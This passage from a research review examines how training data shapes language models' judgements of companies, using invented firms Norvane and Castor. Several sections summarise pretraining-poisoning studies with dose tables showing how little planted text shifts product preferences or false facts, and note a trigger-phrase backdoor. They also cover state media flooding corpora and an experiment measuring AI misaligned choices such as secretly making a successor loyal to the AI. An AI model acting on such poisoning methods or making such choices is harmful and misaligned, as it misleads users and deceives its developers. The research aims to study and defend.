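To guard against some of these problems, a developer can hide the company's name during rewriting and restore it afterwards, although other details may still identify the firm. The developer can also have the model rewrite the same passage twice, once about Norvane and once about Castor. If the model deletes "reckless" only for Castor, what it has learned about the companies' reputations is influencing its edits. Restricting the model to deleting words would prevent most invented details, and a simple program could enforce the rule. However, the result would sometimes be ungrammatical, and deletions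 can still change a sentence's meaning.

### An experiment that would test the proposal

None of the studies discussed here trained a model on text that separates facts from evaluations and then measured entity bias. A small experiment with invented companies could test this without pretraining a model from scratch.

1. **Create the companies.** Invent 20 pairs of chemical firms and write 100 short articles about each firm. Both firms in a pair have the same fines, spills and clean inspections, but the articles about one also contain hostile evaluations.
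2. **Prepare five versions of the articles.** Keep one unchanged, and apply removal, attribution and labelling to three others. For the control version, have the same rewriting model paraphrase the articles while keeping their evaluations.
3. **Train.** Continue pretraining a small open model, such as OLMo 2 1B, on each version mixed with ordinary text. Five repetitions of each would require 25 short training runs. Exchange the roles of the two firms in some repetitions, in case one name simply sounds less trustworthy.
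4. **Test.** Give each model new passages that clearly clear a firm of wrongdoing, and record the probability it assigns to a violation. Then ask about the firms' fines and the critics' opinions, to find out what the model has lost.

The 4,000 articles should be enough to create a measurable prior, given that Waight and colleagues shifted a larger model with 6,400. The main result is the gap, G, between the average probability of a violation for the firms with hostile coverage and for their partners. The effect of a treatment, beyond that of paraphrasing, is

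effect = G(control) − G(treatment).

Suppose the gap is 12 percentage points with the original articles, 10 with the paraphrased ones and 4 with the evaluations removed. Paraphrasing would then account for 2 points of the reduction, and removing the evaluations for the other 6. If attributing the evaluations to their sources left the gap at 10, the model would be learning the insult regardless of who said it. The researchers should test the labelled version both with a "news report" label and with no label, because few ordinary users would benefit if the gap closed only with the label.

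The paired firms have identical records, so a reliable gap after removal would mean the rewriting had missed some evaluations or altered some facts. The experiment would show whether separating facts from evaluations can prevent a reputational prior from forming. For a company such as TEPCO, which already has a reputation, researchers would need Nadkarni and colleagues' method of editing and retraining.

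## Adding text about particular entities during pretraining

A developer can add new text to the corpus, such as articles about Norvane, instead of filtering, swapping or rewriting the text already there. Most of the evidence on this method comes from studies of manipulation, in which researchers tested whether an outsider could make a model prefer one company to another.

### Creating a preference between two products

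Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) produced the first such result in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained five models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. In one experiment, 0.1% of the tokens came from short conversations about 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of facts. The researchers picked a favourite from each pair of products at random, and every conversation about that pair recommended it, for instance by claiming that HP makes more reliable printers than Epson. The conversations about facts always gave the wrong answer, for example that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

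The researchers then put the models through both steps of post-training, asked new questions about the same pairs and compared the probabilities of two opposite answers. The models consistently gave higher probabilities to answers that supported the favoured product or the false fact. The largest model generated the claim that California is bigger than Texas, along with made-up areas for both states.

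The method therefore works whether or not the added text is true, so changing a model's view of Norvane this way shows only that the text had an effect. A developer still needs the inspectors' records to show that the new view is fairer.

Zhang and colleagues also report a lasting effect from only 0.001% of the training data, but for a different attack, which made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They tested the effect on preferences only at 0.1%.

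### How much text it takes

Graf and colleagues measured the effect of smaller amounts of added text. They trained models of five sizes, adding text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. Without it, the models preferred the favoured company in 52% to 55% of comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points the text added to this rate, averaged over the three pairs.

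| Parameters | Pretrained: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | Instruction-tuned: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

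At the lowest percentage dose, larger pretrained models shifted more, mostly because they received more added text. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage gave the largest model 20 times as much added text as the smallest. The smallest model at a dose of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each received somewhat under 300,000 added tokens, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. Doses of about 100,000 tokens or less added 3 to 6.5 points, while every dose above 2.5 million tokens added 18 to 21, whatever the size of the model.

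Adding more than a few million tokens had little further effect, and even with the most added text, the models still chose the other company in more than a quarter of comparisons. The added text was repetitive because each experiment used only 40 written examples. More varied text might have had a larger effect, or the same effect with fewer tokens.

### Whether the preference survives post-training

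At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after instruction tuning, and the largest kept about 14%. When the added questions and answers didn't mark who was speaking, the two largest models kept almost none of the shift (+0.1 and −0.3 points). The scores come from 20 test questions per pair of companies, so some of the remaining two- or three-point shifts may be due to chance.

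This result is less worrying than that of Zhang and colleagues, who found lasting preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters and no clear relation to size. The two studies used different post-training data, and Graf and colleagues did not add a stage of preference training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) suggests that such choices affect whether preferences last. In its experiments on models with existing preferences, training on example responses removed all of these preferences in two models, while sequences that combined preference training with reinforcement learning preserved more of them. The results varied between models.

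The language of post-training may matter too. After training a model on Chinese state news, Waight and colleagues gave it ordinary post-training in English, but its answers in Chinese remained more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. Developers who correct a reputation in English should therefore also check the model's answers in other languages.

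Post-training can also introduce new preferences. GPT-4o had rated the answers in the preference data for the open model Tulu 3. Parikh looked at categories in which GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one the pretrained Tulu model favoured. Preference training moved Tulu's choices towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 percentage points (90% interval 2 to 14). Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data, so the match is approximate. Still, if a developer corrects a brand's reputation in pretraining, preference training could undo the correction when the model rating the answers favours a different brand.

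### Adding text about AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining*, which studied what models learn about AI systems as a class, found the largest lasting effect. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, then told each model that it was an AI and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes. For example, an AI designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

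The researchers trained one model on ordinary text and another on text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. For other models, they added artificial articles, lectures and stories about AI systems in similar scenarios. These texts made up about 1% of the training data and showed the AI behaving either badly or well and giving its reasons. In some versions, the researchers added such texts only in a short final stage of one billion tokens, half of which came from these texts. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The researchers wrote no texts for the held-out scenarios.

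| Training text | Before post-training | Before, held-out scenarios | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

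Adding good examples worked much better than filtering. It lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points before post-training and by 22 afterwards, while filtering lowered it by 14 points before and 4 afterwards. One reason may be that the filtered model had little information for predicting what an AI would do. Its answers on personality tests were closer to random guessing than those of the other models.

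Adding bad examples throughout training had a smaller effect, and post-training reversed it, so that the model ended up making fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that this model may have been easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found with text from 4chan. But the models that saw bad examples only at the end stayed worse than the ordinary model, so timing can determine whether added text helps or harms. Each model was trained only once, using about 20,000 GPU hours, so nobody knows how much these figures would vary by chance.

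The content of the examples also mattered. The researchers rewrote public-domain novels to include kindly AI companions, such as one for Huckleberry Finn, but these stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the articles did. This may be largely because the articles described situations like those in the test. For Norvane, this suggests that articles about inspections might change how a model judges inspections but not how it judges the firm's credit risk.

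The added text modestly reduced general ability. The average score on seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers added good examples throughout training, and to 47% when they added them at the end. Text about one company would be a much smaller part of the corpus and would probably lower scores less.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about timing. The researchers inserted short comments into about 10% of the training documents. In each comment, an imagined assistant assessed the preceding text against a written set of principles. Some models saw these comments throughout pretraining, and others saw the same comments only near the end. On unfamiliar moral dilemmas, models that saw the comments late did no better than models that saw none. Early comments reduced risky choices by about 4 percentage points more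 than late ones in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and by 19 points more in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text.

Both results could be right, since text added late in training may be enough to teach a model how to act in familiar scenarios, while broader principles may take longer to learn. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the benefit also shrank when post-training used ordinary responses that did not match the imagined assistant. A correction to a company's reputation might likewise need supporting examples in post-training.

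It is unclear how far either study applies to reputations, because both mainly tested the choices a model makes when playing the part of an AI, not how it judges somebody else's conduct. A model can learn to act well as an assistant and still treat Norvane as untrustworthy.

### Changing a prior or giving the evidence more weight

These experiments create or shift a preference. The proposal to separate facts from reputation has another aim, which is to stop the name from changing the verdict when the evidence is clear. Adding a weight to the earlier version of Bayes' rule shows the difference:

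odds of a violation after reading = prior odds × Lᵐ.

L is the same ratio of probabilities as before, and m is the weight the model gives to the document. A perfect reasoner has m = 1. Suppose a model has m = 0.25 and starts with odds of 4:1 that Norvane broke the rules. This model learns much too little from the document. The table shows the probability of guilt it assigns after reading a document that favours innocence by 100:1, and after reading one that favours guilt by 100:1.

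| Change to the model | Prior odds of guilt | m | Document clears Norvane | Document incriminates Norvane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4:1 | 0.25 | 56% | 93% |
| Some praise added | 1:4 | 0.25 | 7% | 44% |
| More praise added | 1:40 | 0.25 | 1% | 7% |
| More weight on evidence | 4:1 | 1 | 4% | Over 99% |

Adding praise stops the model from convicting Norvane when the document clears it, but the model now probably acquits Norvane when the document proves its guilt. This happens even when the praise only brings Norvane's prior down to Castor's. With more praise, the model would acquit Norvane almost regardless of the evidence. Praise for Norvane also doesn't help other firms with bad reputations. Giving the document its full weight corrects both verdicts, and would do so for every firm.

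None of the experiments described here measured this weight. Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both asked models which of two companies was better without providing any evidence about them, so their results show only that added text can change a prior. A developer could distinguish a change in priors from a change in this weight by adding text about half of a group of firms, then testing the model on all of them with documents that settle the answer. If the name's influence shrinks only for the firms in the new text, the text has changed the model's priors about them. If it shrinks equally for the other firms, the model has probably learned to rely less on names.

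### Praise, neutral facts and varied examples

The effect probably depends on what the added text reports. A developer who wants to correct Norvane's reputation could add three kinds of text.

| Added text | Example | Likely effect on the model | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Norvane is the most responsible firm in its industry. | A better prior, whatever the firm's record | Tested with companies and, as examples of good conduct, with AI systems |
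| Neutral facts | Inspectors visited Norvane in March and found no violations. | A prior closer to the record | No direct test on reputations |
| Varied examples | Accounts of inspections that Norvane passed and failed, with the reasons for each result | Possibly more weight on the reasons and less on the name | No direct test on reputations |

Neutral facts are the safest choice because they are true and fill a gap in the coverage, but it takes many of them to outweigh a large number of reports about violations. In the earlier example, Norvane's violations produced 300 articles and Castor's produced five. Adding one article for every clean inspection (38 per firm) would still leave violations as the subject of 89% of the articles about Norvane's inspections (300 of 338), compared with 12% for Castor (5 of 43).

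To match the record, in which 5% of inspections found a violation, the training data would need 5,700 articles about clean inspections at Norvane and 95 about clean inspections at Castor. That is about 150 articles for each of Norvane's clean inspections. Norvane would also have 60 times as much of this coverage as Castor, and how often a company is mentioned can by itself affect a model's judgements. Removing repeated reports first would reduce the amount of new text needed.

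Varied examples seem the most promising way to change how the model weighs the evidence, because the name no longer predicts the outcome, so the model has to use the details. But Norvane failed only two inspections, so a developer can't write many different accounts of its failures without inventing some, which would put false accusations into the corpus. The developer could instead use true accounts of many firms, or accounts of invented firms, and test whether what the model learns carries over to Norvane.

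The closest experiment on mixed text concerns facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining four models on true and false answers to the same questions, such as whether Paris or Marseille is the capital of France. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the examples were false, 27% to 33% of the time when half were false, and more than 55% of the time when at least 90% were false. The share of unclear answers stayed about the same.

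The balance of the text affected the models, but evenly mixed text did not make them more hesitant. If reputations work the same way, adding equal amounts of praise and blame might make a model trust Norvane only some of the time, without relying more on the evidence. The comparison is loose, because true and false answers contradict each other, while reports of a passed and a failed inspection can both be true. Varied examples also include the reasons for each result, which Churina and colleagues' examples did not need.

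Researchers have had some success with balancing labelled examples after pretraining, as in Song and colleagues' work on shopping agents. Nobody seems to have tested whether varied text in pretraining would make a model rely less on a company's name.

### How interested parties could use the same method

Zhang and colleagues point out that companies have a financial reason to make models recommend their products. Norvane could publish large amounts of favourable text about itself, and a competitor could publish hostile text. Neither would need access to a developer's systems if the developer collected the text from the web.

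Governments already influence training data on a large scale, perhaps without intending to. Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public training dataset, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with these articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning some political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%.

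Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the text. A developer who excluded official sources would miss most of these documents. Comparing the wording of documents works better, but it requires a collection of the original articles. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles that could help, and its researchers have used the collection to identify state media in pretraining data.

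Waight and colleagues also compared models' answers across 37 countries that each have a largely distinct language. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government. This is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that each of their studies, taken alone, has other possible explanations. They argue that companies, interest groups and religious organisations could influence models in the same way, and that governments now have more reason to try.

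Supplying data directly to developers may become another way to add such text. *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Chinese government has launched a plan to produce and export high-quality training data, which could influence how models portray the world. Developers may find it hard to refuse free, well-organised text, particularly in languages where little else is available.

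Developers can record where each passage came from and give less weight to sources that anybody can add to, as Graf and colleagues recommend. They also need rules for the text they add themselves. If a developer adds articles about Norvane's clean inspections because Norvane's lawyers complained, Castor and every smaller firm without lawyers will be at a disadvantage. Such favouritism would be easier to detect if developers took the facts from public records, applied the same rule to every firm in an industry and published the added text.

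## Fine-tuning on rebalanced examples

A fine-tuning dataset is usually small enough that a developer can count how often each company receives a favourable label and change that balance without pretraining the model again. Wang and colleagues tested this on a real retailer in their advertising study.

### Rebalancing one retailer's labels

The Microsoft researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen-7B on 700,000 examples, each consisting of a search, an advertisement and a label such as "good", "fair" or "bad". The resulting model estimates the probability that an advertisement is relevant to a search.

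To measure the effect of a retailer's name, the researchers took 2,000 real pairs of searches and advertisements in which the search named no company. They then put each of six retailers' names into every advertisement in turn and left everything else unchanged. For the search "black hat", for example, the same offer appeared once as Retailer A's and once as Retailer C's. The paper doesn't give the retailers' real names but describes Retailer A as large and widely recognised.

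The researchers then trained two more versions of the model, one after removing a random half of Retailer A's examples and the other after removing half of the examples in which its advertisements were labelled good or fair. The table shows the average estimated relevance in each case.

| Training data | Retailer A | Average of the other five | Retailer A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 700,000 examples | 59.6% | 58.1% | +1.5 |
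| Random half of A's examples removed | 61.7% | 60.3% | +1.4 |
| Half of A's good and fair examples removed | 59.7% | 59.7% | 0.0 |

Removing favourable examples eliminated Retailer A's lead, while removing examples at random hardly changed it. The paper shifts its scores by undisclosed constants to protect company data, so the differences between retailers are more meaningful than the absolute scores.

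Retailer A's own score stayed almost the same, and its lead disappeared because the other retailers' scores rose. In the control run, which removed examples at random, all six scores rose by 1.7 to 3.0 points. Compared with that run, removing favourable examples lowered Retailer A's score by 2.0 points and the others' by an average of 0.6. It also deleted fewer examples, so having less data about Retailer A can't explain the result.

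The change seems specific to Retailer A. Among the other five retailers, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 4.9 points in the original model and 3.6 points after either kind of removal. The intervention probably changed the model's prior about Retailer A without reducing its reliance on names in general, so a developer would have to repeat the work for every company whose name has too much influence.

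Wang and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may account for part of a 1.5-point change. They also don't report whether the retrained models still judged relevance accurately. The preference was already small before retraining. The same model gave an advertisement recruiting engineers a relevance of 0.270 when a search asked for jobs for females and 0.867 when it asked for jobs for males, but the researchers did not try to rebalance the data on gender.

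### Why random removal has little effect

Suppose Retailer A has 10,000 examples, of which 8,000 have a favourable label (good or fair).

| Examples kept | Favourable | Bad | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Random half | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Half of the favourable ones, all of the bad ones | 4,000 | 2,000 | 67% |

A model can lower its training loss by learning that Retailer A's name goes with a favourable label 80% of the time. Removing examples at random leaves that pattern intact, but removing half of the favourable examples cuts the odds of a favourable label from 4:1 to 2:1.

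A developer can also aim for a particular share. If f is the present share of favourable labels and t is the target, the fraction of favourable examples to keep is

k = t(1 − f) / [f(1 − t)].

If other retailers average 60%, the fraction of favourable examples to keep is k = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.375. Keeping 3,000 of the 8,000 favourable examples leaves 5,000 examples in total, of which 60% are favourable. Wang and colleagues don't report the real shares and tested only the removal of half, so their result may have been close to zero partly by luck. Removing more examples could have put Retailer A at a disadvantage.

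The other retailers' average isn't always the right target. Retailer A may sell more kinds of product, so that its advertisements suit more searches and the original labels were accurate. Knowing this could help when an advertisement says little about what is for sale. As with name swapping, equal shares are right for Norvane and Castor only because their records are the same.

### Hiding the company's name instead

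Wang and colleagues also tested the simpler remedy of removing the company's name from the advertisement when the model is in use. They measured performance against human labels with AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random relevant advertisement above a random irrelevant one.

| Kind of search | Number of pairs | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not ask for a company | 1,203 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
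| Asks for a particular company | 519 | 0.804 | 0.766 |

Hiding the name when the user hasn't asked for a company completely removes the preference for Retailer A without affecting performance. The researchers suggest using the search to decide when to hide the name.

GPT-4o, which they tested without fine-tuning, did slightly better without names on both kinds of search. Its accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.1% when the search didn't ask for a company, and from 58.8% to 59.9% when it did. They ran this test only once, and GPT-4o's answers vary between runs, so the differences may be due to chance.

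### When a model should rely on reputation

Reputation is useful when sources contradict each other and a model has no other way to decide between them. Suppose a public register and a social media user give different birth dates for the same person, and one of the dates must be correct. If the register is right 90% of the time and the user 60% of the time, the odds in favour of the register's date are

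(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6) = 6:1.

If the user posts the same date again, the odds should stay at 6:1, because the second post adds no evidence. If an equally reliable and independent user gives the same date, the odds should fall to 4:1.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested thirteen open models on conflicts of this kind. They invented the people, organisations and sources so that the models couldn't rely on the reputations of real newspapers or agencies. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. But when the prompt showed the same social media user's table twice, all thirteen favoured that user's claim over the government's. The repetition shifted their answers by an average of 30 percentage points.

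A second user's agreement had a similar effect (34 points) when it came in a separate table. When one table named both users, the effect was only 6 points. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people making the claim. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but it did not restore most models' original preferences.

The researchers then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to ignore repetition while keeping its preferences between sources. They used the original model as a "teacher" and trained a copy, the "student", to minimise

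L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' answer probabilities. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to give the same answer when one table appears twice. A short final stage used only the first term.

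Schuster and colleagues trained a model on 1,500 conflicts between claims from newspapers and claims from individuals, then tested it on government and social media sources, which were absent from the training data. They also prompted the model to consider credibility. When a claim from a government source conflicted with a claim with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, and the preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. These are averages over seven training runs, each of which took less than an hour. The main results don't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the training, and the researchers don't know whether the method works on ordinary documents.

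The preference they preserve depends on who makes a claim, whereas entity bias is a response to whom the claim is about. There is good reason for a model to give more weight to an inspectors' report about Norvane than to an anonymous post about it. But if the model treats a report clearing a firm as reliable, its verdict should be the same whether the report names Norvane or Castor.

Their method could be adapted to enforce this. The teacher would judge a passage with the company's name hidden, and the student would be trained to give the same answer with the name shown. This wouldn't need human labels, but the training should use only passages that contain enough information to settle the answer. The loss would also need its other term, to preserve the model's answers to questions where the company's record matters. None of the studies discussed here has tested this approach.

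Deciding which source preferences to preserve is a separate problem. Schuster and colleagues believe that trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than official accounts. Credibility also depends on the subject. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, although newspapers come above individuals in the general ranking.

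Even a correct reputation doesn't help if the model misuses it. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), an earlier benchmark called Learn2Discern distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct estimate of it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gives an example of the second failure. Researchers told two models that a predictor was right 25% of the time on questions with four options, which is no better than guessing, and then gave them its prediction. Both models moved substantially towards the predicted answer, even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right, which should have ruled that answer out. Khan and colleagues found a related inconsistency. Models often treated a source's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave it in years or as a founding date.

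### Fine-tuning on debiased text

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Fraunhofer researchers tested whether fine-tuning existing models on text from their pipeline, which deletes stereotypes and swaps words that refer to different groups, makes the models less biased. They fine-tuned three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the gender version of the data. For comparison, they fine-tuned control models on a similar amount of unaltered text about men and women. Many earlier studies, including Bartl and Leavy's, lacked this control.

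The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. For the last two bias tests, the researchers had the models complete sentences such as "The nurse is a" 2,000 times and scored the balance between words for women and men. The table shows those scores as the share of words for women.

| Test (ideal value) | Original model | Unaltered text | Plain swaps | Careful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
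| CrowS-Pairs (50%) | 64.1% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| RedditBias (0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| HONEST (0%) | 14.7% | 12.4% | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| BBQ, unclear questions (0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Women in stereotypically female jobs (50%) | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
| Women in stereotypically male jobs (50%) | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |
| Common-sense accuracy (100%) | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

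The two debiased versions did better than the original model on all four standard bias tests, but the control model did better still on three. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from training on more news, encyclopedia articles and web pages. That training also explains the loss of about six points in common-sense accuracy, since the control model lost as much. Results were also mixed for the smaller models and for models trained on the gender-neutral text by Bartl and Leavy.

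The altered text changed the models' results on the occupation test. Compared with the control, careful swaps raised the share of women by about 28 percentage points in stereotypically male jobs and 14 in stereotypically female ones. This nearly balanced the male jobs and made the female jobs less balanced, as expected from swaps in only one direction.

The researchers offer several explanations for the weak results on the standard tests. Their dataset had 18.7 million tokens, which is tiny compared with the text from which the models had learned their stereotypes. Deleting stereotypes from pretraining data can keep a model from learning them, but a model that has already learned them won't necessarily lose them just because the fine-tuning data leaves them out. It needs examples that contradict them. Finally, the benchmarks measure different things and often give conflicting results.

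### Training on exercises designed for people

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) gave models explicit examples of how to respond to a stereotype. They adapted five exercises from a psychological programme that helps people break habits of prejudice. In these exercises, a person might replace the stereotype with a fairer statement, imagine somebody who contradicts it, look for facts about the individual, take that individual's perspective, or recall a positive encounter with a member of the group.

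Llama 3.3 70B wrote the training examples. In one, a company refuses to promote non-binary employees because it doubts that they can lead. The response identifies the stereotype and describes the achievements of an imagined non-binary leader called Zephyr. Examples with imagined people are more questionable, because they are written as if the model remembers working with a colleague who never existed. Each training run used 500 such examples and 100 ordinary instructions.

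The researchers compared this training with self-revision, in which a model answers a question and is then prompted to apply an exercise and remove any bias from its answer. Self-revision doesn't change the model or its training data. The table shows how much each method reduced bias, as a simple average of the paper's six scores from CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, BBQ and two tests of how models link pronouns to occupations.

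| Model | Training alone | Self-revision alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 points | 6.6 points | 8.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 points | 6.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.6 points | 5.4 points | 4.2 points |

Almost all of the improvement came from self-revision. Training increased that improvement in the smallest model and slightly reduced it in the larger two. Of the 18 results for training alone, only two were clearly better and one was clearly worse. The paper gives inconsistent BBQ scores for the smallest model, but even with the more favourable scores, the average benefit of training would be below one point.

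Raj and colleagues also report that their methods transfer between kinds of bias. For instance, training on examples about gender reduced models' bias about other characteristics by up to 14.8 points. They attribute this transfer mainly to the versions with self-revision. But the revision prompt applies to any group, so the transfer is weak evidence that the models learned a general skill from the training examples.

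Self-revision doubles the time per answer, and combining it with training can make the model evasive. On 50 prompts that tend to produce hurtful completions, the combination lowered the smallest model's average harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 out of 6, but raised its score for refusing or deflecting from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2. Training alone lowered the harm score to 0.76 without increasing refusals. The study did not train a control model on an equal number of neutral examples, so even this small gain may not come from the exercises.

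### What could explain the different results

One possible explanation is that examples of the desired judgement teach a model more than ordinary text does. The advertising data paired each case with the right label, as did the balanced examples that reduced the preference for Amazon in Song and colleagues' shopping agents. The Fraunhofer text contained no judgements. A model trained on it could learn that women appear more often as engineers, but it would have to infer from this that it should answer "unknown" to an unclear question in BBQ.

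Fine-tuning on examples of good judgement has also corrected a bias unrelated to reputation, the tendency of models to assume that recent trends will continue. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) trained models on forecasts that a rational forecaster would make from the same information. This corrected the bias on new data, including in predictions of stock returns.

Raj and colleagues' results suggest that demonstrations aren't enough if they look too different from the test. Their training examples are responses to openly prejudiced statements. In a typical BBQ question, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the model is asked which of them was the secretary. Nobody in the question has said anything prejudiced, so the model may not apply the exercises to it. The revision prompt explicitly tells the model to apply one. The effect may also be weak because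 there were few training examples.

Similarity between training and test data can also explain much of the Fraunhofer result. The altered text had its clearest effect on sentences about occupations, which are more like the training sentences than BBQ's questions are. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on swapped text works well on some datasets or kinds of stereotype but generalises poorly to others.

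*Self-Debias* (2026) gives some further support to training on demonstrations. Its method, which trains a model to correct its own reasoning, raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B on 1,000 BBQ questions from 91.1% to 97.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning without the self-correction objective did about as well when the models answered directly. The objective mattered only when the researchers asked the models to revise their answers.

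These studies differ in too many ways to separate the two explanations. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a separate copy of one model on each of four equal-sized datasets: ordinary articles about inspections, ordinary articles about loans, labelled judgements about inspections, and labelled judgements about loans. In all four, the company's name would give no clue to the outcome. Researchers would then test each copy on new inspection reports. If labelled judgements about loans helped as much as those about inspections, the format of the examples would matter more than their subject.

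For Norvane, the developer would probably do best to fine-tune on labelled inspection reports, half of which clear the company and half of which don't, with the same balance for every other company. Norvane has too few failed inspections for this, so most of the examples would have to be about invented companies, as with varied examples in pretraining. The test should then include Norvane itself, and questions in other formats, such as whether to lend the company money. Post-training left the internal representations behind stereotypes largely unchanged in the models that Yahia and colleagues studied, so a preference that disappears on inspection reports could still affect a loan decision.

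## Checking whether the change worked and what it damaged

Suppose a developer changes the text about Norvane, retrains the model, and finds that it now judges the company guilty less often. The drop could be due to the new text, the extra training itself, or chance, or it could have happened because the model lost information about Norvane.

### A test plan

| Step | False conclusion it prevents |
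|---|---|
| 1. Run every test on the untouched model | The edit caused a behaviour that the model already had |
| 2. Train a control model with an equally large but neutral change | The content of the edit reduced the bias, when any further training would have done so |
| 3. Repeat both kinds of training with several random seeds | The edit moved the score, when a second run on the same text would have moved it as far |
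| 4. Test companies and tasks that the edit left out | The model relies less on names in general, when it has only learned about the companies or questions in the new text |
| 5. Ask for facts about the company | The prejudice has gone, when the model has lost its knowledge of the company |
| 6. Try the model in its intended use | Decisions have improved, when only a benchmark score has |

The control corpus should differ from the edited corpus only in the content being tested. The BabyLM control runs did not fully achieve this. If the developer deleted 55 negative sentences about Norvane to make the edited corpus, they should delete 55 other sentences about Norvane to make the control, rather than 55 sentences about an unrelated topic.

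A control also helps developers avoid mistaking regression to the mean for an effect of the change. If a developer audits 1,200 companies and picks the one with the worst score, that score was probably due partly to chance. The company will tend to score better in the next run even if the training data about it stays the same.

For the fourth step, the developer should set some companies aside before writing any new text. Kim, Kim and Johnson (2024) did this with social groups in *ABLE*. They trained BERT to predict whether a stereotype presents a group as competent and whether it presents the group as conservative. The predictions were more than 99% accurate on the groups used in training, but on ten held-out groups accuracy was 81% for competence and 87% for conservatism.

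### How far a score moves by chance

A benchmark score depends partly on which sentences the benchmark happens to contain. If a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in a share p of n pairs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 1,500 pairs and a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 1,500), or 1.29 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about ±2.5 points. The revised version of CrowS-Pairs that Yahia and colleagues used has 1,677 pairs, which narrows the interval only to ±2.4 points. For the 72 pairs about physical appearance, the interval is about ±11.5 points.

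These intervals apply to one model's score. When two models are compared on the same test, only the pairs on which their preferences differ affect the result, and the standard error of the difference is roughly √(share of pairs that differ / n). Suppose the test has 1,500 pairs and retraining changes the model's preference on 300 of them, 165 towards the less stereotyped sentence and 135 the other way. The score improves by two points, but the interval is ±2.3 points, so the improvement could be due to the choice of test sentences. If only 150 preferences change, 90 towards the less stereotyped sentence and 60 the other way, the score still improves by two points, but the interval narrows to ±1.6 and the choice of sentences is unlikely to explain the improvement.

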